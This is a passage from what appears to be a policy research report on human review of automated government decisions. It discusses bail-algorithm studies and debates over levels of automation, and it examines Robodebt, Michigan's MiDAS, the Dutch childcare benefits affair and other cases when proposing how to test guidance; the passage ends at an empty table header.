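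EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Similarly, HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington laboratory study in which participants received simulated AI advice on whom to interview and made choices that reflected the racial bias built into it. Neither experiment involved officials applying a statute, a task that leaves less room for personal preference than hiring does.

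### Comparing three arrangements when some outcomes are unseen

To choose a level of automation, an agency needs to compare the decisions of officials alone, officials with the software's advice, and the software alone on the same kind of case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for making this comparison without letting the software decide any cases.

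Their example comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signature or require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers computed a recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in only a randomly chosen half. They counted release as correct if the person would behave well once released, and cash bail as correct if the person would not.

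Nobody sees what people given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Cash bail was a mistake for those who would have behaved well, but those mistakes don't appear in the records. Researchers therefore can't calculate either group's error rate, but they can calculate the difference between the two rates, as these invented figures for two groups of 1,000 show.

| | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
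|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved well | 590 | 560 |
| Released and committed a crime | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail, but would have behaved well | N − 590 | N − 560 |

*N* is the number of people in each group who would behave well if released. It is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Advice therefore led to 10 fewer wrong releases and 30 more unnecessary bail decisions, a net increase of 20 errors whatever *N* is.

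The software alone is harder to assess. In the 943 cases where the judge saw no recommendation, the PSA would have required cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released. Their later behaviour shows whether the judge or the PSA was right. But the PSA would also have released 89 people for whom the judge required cash bail, and no one can know what they would have done if the judge had not required it. The software's result therefore lies in a range, from least favourable if all 89 would have offended to most favourable if none would have. The researchers can narrow this range with data from the cases where the judge saw the recommendation, but they cannot reduce it to a single number.

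In interim data on 1,891 cases, showing judges the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) made no significant difference to the share of wrong decisions. Judges agreed with the PSA about 6 percentage points more often when they saw its recommendation, so they did take notice of it. The PSA alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues got a similar result when they gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024 that is now far behind the best models.

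Auditors can usually find wrongful refusals of housing benefit, because they can check a tenant's rent and income whether or not the office paid her. Errors are harder to find when software predicts what claimants will do. If the office suspends every claimant whom the software expects to hide income, it never learns which of them would have reported it honestly.

The method also treats each case as separate, although officials learn from one case to the next. An official who sees advice on Monday may handle Tuesday's unaided claims differently, and may check less carefully after six months of good advice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about designing trials for effects that change in this way. One option is to assign the software to whole groups of officials instead of to single cases. This separates officials who see the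 advice from those who don't, but the trial then needs many more officials.

### Most judges do worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses another way to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, bail cases are assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges release many more people than others. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80 percent see misconduct in 10 percent of those released, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 11 percent. Extending the trend suggests 12 percent if everyone were released. Estimates like this show how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as a given judge but had chosen them by score.

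When judges overrode the algorithm, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points (15 percent) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better to pick their overrides at random. Even random overrides raise the error rate whenever the software is right more than half the time, because they change correct outputs at the same rate as wrong ones.

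The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

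These results differ from those in Dane County, where the algorithm did worse than the judges. The places and tools were different, and part of the explanation may also be that the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same number of people, so they measure which is better at distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail more often than judges imposed it, so its extra errors partly reflect a strict threshold. An agency could change that threshold, so one that finds its software doing badly should check whether doing so would fix the problem before it hires reviewers.

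Bail judges are also an imperfect guide to how benefit officials review automated output, because judges have to predict what someone will do and can't check the answer when they decide. A housing official can check a doubtful fact, for example by asking a tenant whether her brother still lives with her.

### Does the level of automation predict performance?

Agencies would need less of this measuring if they could predict how well people would perform from the level of automation. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) came closest to showing that this is possible when they pooled 18 experiments on automation. They concluded that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but also reduces situation awareness and leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails. These losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. For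 a housing office, the risky step would be moving from showing facts to proposing a decision.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that most of those experiments gave students simple laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 used participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning list the results of those four and add their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. The table shows what happened as automation increased.

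| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after taking over | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their own field | Worse | No figure | No clear change |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic task | No clear change | No figure | No clear change |
| Air traffic controllers | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Airline pilots | Better | No figure | No figure |
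| Nuclear plant operators | No clear change | No figure | Better |

The predicted pattern does not appear here, and the nuclear operators' awareness rose when it was predicted to fall. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the concept of levels is faulty and that refining it will not help. They also report that several airlines based policies on a fixed scale of levels, then dropped the scale because pilots switch parts of the autopilot on and off in many combinations.

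Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to David Kaber, an engineer who accepts that individual experiments conflict but defends levels of automation as a handy tool. Kaber argues that levels are the best thing human-factors researchers can offer designers, and that designers shouldn't have to give them up before there is a replacement. As a remedy, Kaber proposes finer-grained models, tested on problems closer to real work. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that researchers have had 65 years to make the approach predict something, and that a bad prediction is not useful just because no better one exists.

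In a 2020 reply, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test of the trade-off, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The table lends some support to this argument, because the trade-off is mainly about what happens when automation fails, and only the study of air traffic controllers has a figure for that. "No clear change" is also weak evidence of no effect, since it means only that a difference was not statistically significant, and experiments with specialists tend to be small.

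So Jamieson and Skraaning have not shown that the trade-off is absent from complex work, but its defenders have little evidence that it exists there. The case is weaker still for government, because none of these five experiments involved administrative decisions. The closest government equivalent to an operator suddenly having to take control of a reactor is a benefit office whose software goes down for a week. An official who reviews claims one at a time is in a different position. Levels of automation remain useful for stating who decides, which the law requires an agency to know, but agencies should not use them to forecast how many errors officials will catch.

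### When review works

The best-known example of government officials correcting automated errors comes from child protection. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined call workers who use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need investigation. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the inputs to the score. The faulty scores had less effect on the workers' decisions because they still had the correct family history in their data system and were free to contradict the score.

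*Independent information*, which the software does not have, seems to have been important both there and among the most accurate bail judges. How officials use it also matters, because the less accurate judges had extra information too, and it made their decisions worse.

*Time* is harder to judge from the evidence. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers who have the final say. A participant suggested that caseworkers might be short of time and that, with quality-assurance staff monitoring them, they might have to write a report whenever they depart from the advice. Nobody measured whether this happens, but if it does, caseworkers have an incentive to agree with the tool because disagreeing takes longer. A housing office could make the effort more equal by asking for short written reasons in a random sample of all cases, including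 those where the official agreed.

Officials need the authority to disagree with the software, but the bail studies show that authority is not enough, because those judges had plenty of it and mostly used it badly. The consequences of being wrong also matter. In a natural experiment with bail judges, Albright found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. A likely reason is that judges who followed the algorithm would get less of the blame if the defendant reoffended. A housing official may likewise feel safer signing a wrong refusal that the software recommended than granting a claim it recommended refusing.

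Stronger public accountability does not necessarily make officials better at correcting automated errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their old habits. Elections make judges fear one kind of error, releasing a defendant who then commits a crime. Similarly, an agency that holds officials to account only for overpayments should expect them to accept automated refusals with little scrutiny.

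Officials need feedback on whether their decisions were right, because they learn little from practice alone. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they couldn't learn when to overrule the AI because they never found out how their choices turned out. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

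When software makes few errors, the officials who review its output get little feedback on whether they catch them. An official who reviews 80 proposals a day, of which 0.5 percent are wrong, receives about two wrong proposals a week. If auditors recheck one case in 20, the official will hear about one of those errors every ten weeks. The office would teach its staff more if it rechecked every case they changed and mixed in old claims whose correct answers it already knows.

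The office could also use records of this kind to identify which officials are good at reviewing. If they differ as much as the bail judges did, the office will gain more from sending doubtful claims to its best reviewers than from giving everyone the same training. It can't order the rest to follow the software, because that would fetter their discretion. It could ask a colleague to check their overrides before these take effect, though officials may then stop overruling the software to avoid the second opinion. A cautious office would try this check first on claims that the software proposes to grant and an official wants to refuse, where a mistaken override could cause a tenant to lose her home.

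## Can past successes and failures test the guidance?

Researchers can use past programmes to test a whole guide, whereas experiments on reviewers test one assumption behind it at a time. This is possible because agencies have already chosen levels of automation for millions of decisions, and the results are partly on record. In a *retrospective test*, researchers give raters only what an agency knew before it launched a system. The raters use the guide to choose a level of automation, and the researchers compare that level with what happened.

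The file on each system should describe the statute, any legal advice, the data, the expected number of cases, the results of pilots, the appeal route and the level of automation that the agency planned. It should leave out the programme's name and everything that came to light after launch. A second team, which has not seen the ratings, should decide whether serious harm followed. That team should also judge whether a different level of automation would probably have prevented the harm, because outcomes also depend on other factors.

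### Scoring a guide

Here, a guide *warns* about a system if it recommends using less automation than the agency planned or delaying the launch. The guide's *sensitivity* is the share of failures it warns about, and its *specificity* is the share of successes it does not warn about. These invented results cover 10 failures and 40 successes.

| Guide | Failures it warns about | Successes it warns about | Sensitivity | Specificity |
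|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about everything | 10 of 10 | 40 of 40 | 100% | 0% |
| Cautious | 9 of 10 | 30 of 40 | 90% | 25% |
| Selective | 7 of 10 | 6 of 40 | 70% | 85% |

A test that used only failures would rank the first guide highest, even though that guide gives the same answer every time. The test therefore needs successes too, which are harder to collect because nobody holds inquiries into them.

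Failures make up a fifth of the cases in this table and are probably much rarer in practice. If 40 of every 1,000 planned systems would fail, the selective guide would flag 28 of them and about 144 of the 960 sound ones, so only 16 percent of the systems it flagged would fail. For the cautious guide, under 5 percent would. This many false warnings may be acceptable if a warning leads to a two-week pilot, but they are expensive if it means that officials handle every case by hand for years.

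### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid social security. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes the method. Software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period under review, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and then correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would assign A$500 to every fortnight of the year and wrongly flag six months of unreported income.

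The scheme treated anyone who could not explain the discrepancy as owing the money. This reversed the burden of proof for people who might have to find payslips from years before. Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Robodebt was fully automated in its main phase, from 2016. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission's finding of "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) reports that a compliance officer handled every investigation before Robodebt. Officers investigated about 20,000 files a year, chosen because an overpayment looked most likely, according to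 the law blog barnoldlaw (2023).

Robodebt failed because it calculated debts from average income and reversed the burden of proof, so that people who did not respond were given debts. Removing the officers does not explain the failure, because a debt based only on an average would have been just as unlawful if an officer had calculated it. Later versions of the scheme brought back some staff, as BTW Media notes, but the government went on raising debts from averages until November 2019. The court case also covered people whose debts the Commonwealth had worked out from payslips and bank statements, sometimes after the same kind of automated letter. The judge thought their claims were weak.

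Full automation still made the harm much larger. It raised the number of people affected from about 20,000 a year to roughly 100,000, and it removed the employees most likely to notice that a casual worker's income varies. Appeals did little to help. *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) reports that the appeal tribunal corrected 0.05 percent of robodebts. The tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging, but the government kept using it. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, nearly three years before the government gave in.

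Whether a guide would have stopped Robodebt depends on which documents the raters see. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the royal commission's account of how the scheme reached Cabinet. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015, ministers received a paper that said the law would need to change. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention legal risk or averaging, and said that no legislation was required.

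Raters who had the lawyers' advice would stop at a guide's first legal question, but raters who had only the Cabinet proposal would probably let the scheme through. Researchers should test a guide on both files. If the guide stops the scheme only when raters have the legal advice, it needs a rule that someone outside the project team sees the original advice.

### One system at two levels

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The software decided some cases alone and passed others to an investigator. The agency later re-examined the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the software-only cases separately from those passed to an investigator. Few agencies have published such a comparison.

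| Who made the fraud finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency overturned 43,928 findings in all, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The better-known figure is the 93 percent error rate reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (December 2016). That rate came from the first 22,427 cases the agency re-examined, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) explains. Comparing it with the 44 percent exaggerates the gap between the levels of automation.

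Even the smaller gap doesn't show how many errors the investigators caught, because the table includes only cases that ended in a fraud penalty and leaves out those that investigators dropped. Suppose the software sent investigators 1,000 suspicions, and 850 were wrong, the same proportion as when it acted alone. If investigators confirmed all 150 correct suspicions and 118 wrong ones, 44 percent of the resulting penalties would be wrong, as in the table, and investigators would have caught 732 of the 850 errors, or 86 percent. But the software may have sent investigators stronger cases than the ones it decided alone. If only 44 percent of those suspicions were wrong, investigators who approved every case would have produced the same table. The agency could have distinguished these two possibilities by choosing at random which cases went to an investigator.

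Forty-four percent is certainly a terrible result for a process with a person in it. An earlier release, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement.

| Reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| Agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
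| Agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| Claimant had not received too much | 5% |
| Hearing office sent the case back | 0.5% |

Michigan had made nearly the same mistake as Australia. It spread each quarter's wages across all the weeks in the quarter and concluded that people had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits, until the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice. At that stage the agency had reversed 47.5 percent of the cases that involved staff. Without the reversals for averaging, the figure would have been about 13 percent. Most of the errors that investigators missed therefore came from averaging, which the investigators were using too.

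The level of automation probably did matter for another part of the decision, which was whether the claimant had the intent that fraud requires. The agency said in its final account that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. (That is hard to reconcile with the 72 percent figure, though the earlier figures cover only part of the staff-involved cases.) Wage records can show an overpayment, but they give little evidence of whether the claimant lied or misread a form, and an official could at least have asked.

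Asking claimants questions helps only if the questions reach them. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), claimants alleged that the agency sent its questionnaires only to online accounts. One of them, Teddy Broe, had stopped using his account when his benefits ended. The agency took Broe's tax refunds in May 2015 and returned the money after reversing its decision that November. The court accepted the allegations as true only to decide whether the claim could go ahead. If they are true, a human investigator relying on the same questionnaires would have missed the claimants' answers just as the software did.

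Appeals brought the errors to light. In August 2015 the agency withdrew 8,500 cases from a backlog of hearings for staff to review. By the time FOX 17 (2015) reported on the review, staff had checked 7,328 cases and upheld 582, or about 8 percent. The law set penalties of up to four times the overpayment (Associated Press, 2017), which made each mistake far more damaging. Michigan has since required a person to verify every fraud finding. Ending the averaging may have done more good than this requirement, given what happened to the cases that investigators did see.

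### Harm with officials involved

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, software selected applications for checking, but officials made the decisions. When they found a mistake, even a small one such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, they often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Tens of thousands of parents got into difficulty, many owing tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all failed the parents.

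A guide that recommends human review would have changed nothing here, because the programme already had it. The repayment rule caused most of the harm, and officials applied it. The software's bias affected an earlier step, the choice of whom to check. Using a guide would have revealed this bias only if the guide covered the selection of cases as well as the final decision. Agencies can easily leave selection out, because being checked is not itself an administrative decision and formally has no legal effect.

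### A grant for millions

South Africa launched its Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 (US$23) a month, in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that regulations of April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases made the automated result final. Software checked bank accounts and government databases. About 16 million people received the grant at first, but by 2022 the number had fallen to 5.6 million.

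In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and in late August 2026 the case was awaiting a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal. Researchers who use the grant as a test case should treat the legal outcome as provisional.

Unlike Robodebt, this system had written authority. It would have passed a guide that required only a regulation permitting the automation. The main error was the definition of income, which was plainly too broad because the check could count any deposit. An applicant could lose the grant over a loan from a cousin or money held for a neighbour. The fall of ten million does not measure the number of such errors, since some people will have found work or stopped applying.

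Officials could not have fixed this by handling every claim. The government estimated the target group at 18.3 million people, so at ten minutes each, one round of applications would take about 1,900 years of working time. Officials would also have refused the same people if the regulations had made them treat every deposit as income too. The government could have addressed the problem at a small fraction of the cost by letting software pay the clear cases and letting applicants explain a deposit to someone with power to accept the explanation. A good guide should be able to lead officials to that answer, so it must offer options other than less automation.

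### Tools that staff cannot override

The strongest recent example of harm from the level of automation itself comes from Australian aged care. For most of a year, an automated tool made the final decision on how much support an older person received at home. In a speech reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), Kate Chaney MP complained to parliament that officials could not change results they believed were wrong. People still worked on these cases, but the decision about support was fully automated because they could not alter it.

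The Ombudsman opened an investigation after complaints, and pressure from the Senate led to a change that lets staff depart from a result that is "clearly incorrect". That wording leaves out results that are only probably wrong, which may well be the larger group.

Here the cause seems easier to isolate, because staff thought they could see the errors and the design stopped them from acting. But the accounts come from critics of the tool, and they report anger and reduced packages instead of an error rate. Officials who want to overrule software are also often mistaken, as most of the bail judges were. To measure the harm from the ban on overrides, the agency would need independent assessors to decide afresh the cases that staff wanted to change.

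Chaney (2026), in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, makes the same complaint about tools for the National Disability Insurance Scheme. These tools are still being introduced, so they have no outcomes to score. Bednarz and Zalnieriute describe an earlier proposal for the scheme, from 2021, to replace caseworkers' evaluations with scores and generate one of 400 template budgets for each person. Critics called it "robo-planning", and the government shelved it that July. Nobody can know whether it would have failed or would have reduced the advantage of applicants who could afford better medical reports, so the test has to leave it out.

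### Systems without a scandal

Successful programmes are hard to identify. In *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, Roehl and Crompvoets (2025) studied four kinds of decision in Denmark between October 2019 and December 2020, using 60 interviews, internal documents and days spent watching caseworkers.

| Decision | Decisions a year | Level | State of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness benefits | 40,000 | 70–80% fully automated | Being introduced |
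| Return to work after long illness | 120,000 | Decision support only | Established |
| Farm subsidies | 37,000 | 70–80% fully automated | Established |
| Property values for tax | 1,700,000 | 70–80% fully automated | Being introduced |

In the three automated programmes, software passed a case to an official when data were missing or the decision needed discretion, as most guides recommend. The farm subsidy system also let farmers catch errors early. Software checks satellite images to see whether a field contains the crop the farmer declared, and an app marks each field green, yellow or red. A farmer who sees red can send in evidence before the agency decides. Robodebt also asked people to explain discrepancies, but they might have to account for a job from years ago rather than a crop from the current season.

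None of this shows that the decisions were right, because Roehl and Crompvoets studied good administration and give no error rates. Much of what they found is worrying. Managers of the illness benefit system did not know how to judge its quality, and one asked whether managers had to judge it. The national tax authority sometimes changed its codes for types of salary without clear warning, so the software could decide illness benefits using missing or faulty data. The municipalities and their suppliers were surprised when journalists and the ombudsman asked whether the automated decisions were correct.

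The two established systems are therefore the best candidates for successes, though only in the sense that no serious harm had come to light. The property system should count as unknown. Its history shows that less automation is not necessarily the safe choice. Denmark built the system because earlier assessments had given near neighbours wildly different values, which was a public scandal.

*When Does Automation in Government Thrive or Flounder?* (Estevez, Janowski and Roseth, 2024), written for the Inter-American Development Bank, covers a broader set of cases, 12 from eight countries and the European Union, in fields from border control to welfare. It identifies four conditions for success: institutional readiness, human capacity, process innovation and support from the whole of government. These conditions concern an agency's ability to automate anything at all. They can't serve as criteria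 for choosing a level of automation, because a well-prepared agency can still automate the wrong decision.

The cases could still serve as successes in a test, but someone independent would first have to check the outcomes, because officials involved in the programmes supplied much of the information. Estevez and colleagues also derived their conditions from these cases, so a guide that used those conditions would need different cases for its test.

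### Trying out a common rule

The five harmful programmes had different causes.

| Programme | Level | Main cause of harm | Would an official with time and authority have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, main phase | Full automation | Unlawful averaging and a reversed burden of proof | Only by refusing to rely on the average |
| MiDAS, software alone | Full automation | Averaged wages, and intent inferred from records | Partly, by asking about intent |
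| Dutch childcare benefits | Decision support | All-or-nothing repayment and biased selection | No, since officials applied the rule |
| South African grant | Full automation | Any deposit could count as income | Only if the regulations had allowed exceptions |
| Australian aged care | Full automation | Staff could not correct results | Yes, where staff were right |

A popular rule is that an official must decide whenever the stakes are high. It flags four of these five cases and misses the Dutch one, where officials already decided. Of the two established Danish systems, it flags the one for farm subsidies, since losing a subsidy can ruin a farm's year, but not the one for return-to-work decisions. Its sensitivity is therefore 80 percent and its specificity 50 percent.

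These percentages are imprecise because there are so few cases. The true sensitivity could lie anywhere between about 28 and 99 percent, and the true specificity could be almost anything. The score also overstates how well the rule works. It counts the warning in the Robodebt case as a success, but the agency could have followed the advice and still issued debts based on averages, as long as officials signed them. Testers should record what the guide required the agency to change and judge whether that change would have prevented the harm. By that stricter standard, the rule clearly succeeds only in the aged care case and partly succeeds in Michigan.

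Adding questions about averaged data, the burden of proof and disproportionate repayments would let the rule catch all five failures. This would be little evidence that the rule works on new cases, because the questions were based on those same failures. Most guides written since 2020 have this problem with Robodebt, which their writers had certainly heard of. Researchers should set some cases aside and use them only to test the finished guide.

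### Hindsight

Raters who know how a case turned out tend to think the outcome was obvious. In 2021 the judge in the Robodebt case wrote that the flaw in averaging should have been plain to ministers and senior officials. Yet when the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the online system as an outside investigator in April 2017, it focused mostly on other problems. The Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) blames poor usability, transparency, planning and testing. According to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017), the report found the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt".

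That was true in a sense, if people supplied complete information. It also shows how a competent reader can examine a programme in detail and miss what everybody later regards as its main problem. A rater in 2026 has hindsight and will not miss it. But the department's lawyers saw the problem without hindsight in 2014, before the scheme existed.

Removing the programme's name won't be enough to stop raters recognising it. Researchers can also change the country, the currency and the type of benefit while keeping the legal structure. At the end, they can ask each rater to guess the real programme and exclude the answers of those who guess correctly. They can also mix famous cases with obscure ones that have similar features. If raters warn about the disguised Robodebt but approve an obscure scheme that averages income in the same way, they are probably remembering the case instead of applying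 the guide.

The person who writes the file has hindsight too. Someone who knows that averaging was the fault will describe the averaging carefully and give the call centre one line. A safer choice would be a writer who has never heard of the programme and works from every document dated before launch. Those documents can take years to become public. The royal commission released many thousands of documents that the lawyers in the first court case had never seen, so a file written in 2021 would have differed from one written today.

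### Famous cases and missing ones

Robodebt became famous because it was enormous, its victims could find lawyers, and the error left a trace in everyone's tax records. A system that wrongly refuses a few hundred people a year, none of whom knows the rule, stays out of the newspapers. Researchers who use scandals as their test cases will therefore learn how guides perform on large, obvious errors, and will mistakenly count systems with less visible errors as successes.

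Counting unnoticed failures as successes can distort the scores in either direction. The selective guide warned about seven of ten failures and six of 40 successes. Suppose five of those 40 successes were really failures. If the guide had warned about four of the five, its true sensitivity would be 73 percent and its specificity 94 percent, both higher than measured. If it had warned about none, its sensitivity would drop to 47 percent. A researcher can't tell which way the scores are distorted without investigating a sample of the supposed successes.

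Good guidance also prevents some of the failures that could be used to test it. When an agency drops a plan because of a warning, the case never enters the test. The remaining failures are disproportionately ones that existing advice missed or where agencies ignored the advice, and a guide that resembles existing advice will do badly on them. Public registers help with part of this problem. Researchers could draw cases at random from all the systems that a government registered in a given year, including those it later abandoned, and investigate each to the same depth. Most of these cases will be uneventful, as ordinary successes are.

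The small number of cases is the hardest limit to overcome. If the guidance catches about 80 percent of failures, researchers would need about 60 failures with usable records from before launch to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. Guidance that caught ten out of ten failures could still have a true rate of only about 70 percent. Splitting one programme into many files doesn't help much. The 433,000 robodebts, for example, share one cause and so count as a single failure.

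### Getting something from a few cases

A dozen cases can still expose gaps in a guide, because one clear miss shows that a question is missing, whether or not such programmes are common. The Dutch affair reveals a gap in any guide that covers only who makes the final decision, and the South African grant reveals one in any guide that treats written authority as settling the legal question.

Applying two guides to the same files is also more informative than scoring either one alone, because the difficulty of the cases affects both. If the guides agree on 10 of 12 systems, researchers can study the other two to find which question caused the disagreement. It would be interesting to compare Canada's Directive with another guide on Robodebt, because the Directive exempts software that only automates a calculation. An official in a hurry could have described income averaging that way, even though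 the scheme replaced officers who used to investigate each person.

The exercise also shows which questions an agency can answer before launch. If raters can't tell from a pre-launch file how long a wrongful refusal would take to correct, real agencies probably couldn't have told either. The guide should then include a way to find out before launch, or replace the question. In the Robodebt file, the useful question would have needed no forecast. The agency could have taken 100 people whose fortnightly earnings were already on record, spread each person's annual income evenly across fortnights, and counted how many would wrongly appear to owe money.

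## What validation should come before public bodies use the guidance?

Canada's government has reviewed its Directive on Automated Decision-Making repeatedly since 2019, and the third and fourth reviews relied largely on consultation. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a consultation draft by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, describes problems their policy team met while helping departments apply the rules. The team had little other evidence, because departments had published only five impact assessments by then, and the draft gives only the team's position.

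The team still found faults in the Directive. At the time, it covered systems used to "recommend or make" a decision, which could suggest that software with a smaller role was exempt. The team had meant to include even software that only recognises text in a client's documents, so they proposed replacing "recommend" with "support". If several departments had independently classified the same systems, they could have exposed the misreading before the Directive took effect.

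The reviews were also slow. The Directive required one every six months, but the changes from the first review took over 18 months to finalise. Bitar and colleagues say this kept the team in "review mode", with less time to help departments, and they proposed a review every two years.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sought feedback on several proposed changes, including one that would make departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the software. These records could help the government check whether its impact levels predict harm, for instance by comparing how badly wrong decisions harm people at Level II and Level III. Counting successful appeals would not be enough, because officials make the final decision at Level III and may already have prevented some errors. The review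 also proposed that AI systems should have "sound, scientifically validated methodologies", which would be a good standard for the questionnaire that assigns the impact levels too.

### Guidelines that practitioners tried out

Researchers who advise software designers have done more to test their guidance. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) collected 168 recommendations for products that use AI and condensed them to 20. Eleven members of the team then looked for examples of each guideline in 13 products and features, and cut the list to 18. Next, the team gave the list to 49 practitioners, assigned each person one of 20 popular products, and asked where the product followed or broke each guideline.

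The practitioners produced 785 usable answers: 313 examples of products following a guideline, 277 of products breaking one, 89 in between, and 106 cases where the guideline did not apply. The 56 cases where they mistook one guideline for another were at least as useful. The team had already reworded the list after its own trial, but some guidelines were still easy to confuse. "Make capabilities clear" and "Make explanations of behavior available" accounted for eight of these cases. The team rewrote them as "Make clear what the system can do" and "Make clear why the system did what it did", and had experts check the revised wording.

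Practitioners also ticked "does not apply" 73 times when they could not find an example. An official who cannot find out how long appeals take might do the same on an impact assessment, and readers of the form would not learn that the agency lacks this information.

Clearer wording would not have settled every disagreement. One practitioner thought a navigation app's information could not be biased, while another noticed that an app's walking times assumed a healthy user. Amershi and colleagues suggest that spotting such problems may require a more diverse set of evaluators. This is a reason to include claimants when testing a guide for government.

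The researchers recruited everyone in the study through mailing lists at one large software company, and they tested whether the guidelines were relevant and clear, not whether they improve products. A follow-up, *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021), came closer to testing that. Researchers randomly assigned 1,043 people to 18 experiments, one per guideline. Each person read about one product that followed the guideline and one that broke it. In the 16 experiments that the researchers counted as successful, people generally thought the product that followed the guideline was more useful. But they had only read about the products, so the result has the same weakness as survey experiments on government decisions.

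Even this much testing was unusual. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) looked at guidelines from Google, Apple and Microsoft, and found that only Microsoft's, by Amershi and colleagues, came with an explicit account of how the company had developed and evaluated them.

### A sequence of tests

A guide to levels of automation needs more testing than this, because a bad choice can cause someone to lose their home. The cheap tests should come first, since an expensive trial would be wasted if two offices read the guide differently. The numbers below are suggestions. Whoever runs the tests should set and publish the pass marks before collecting any data.

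| Step | Question | Method | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
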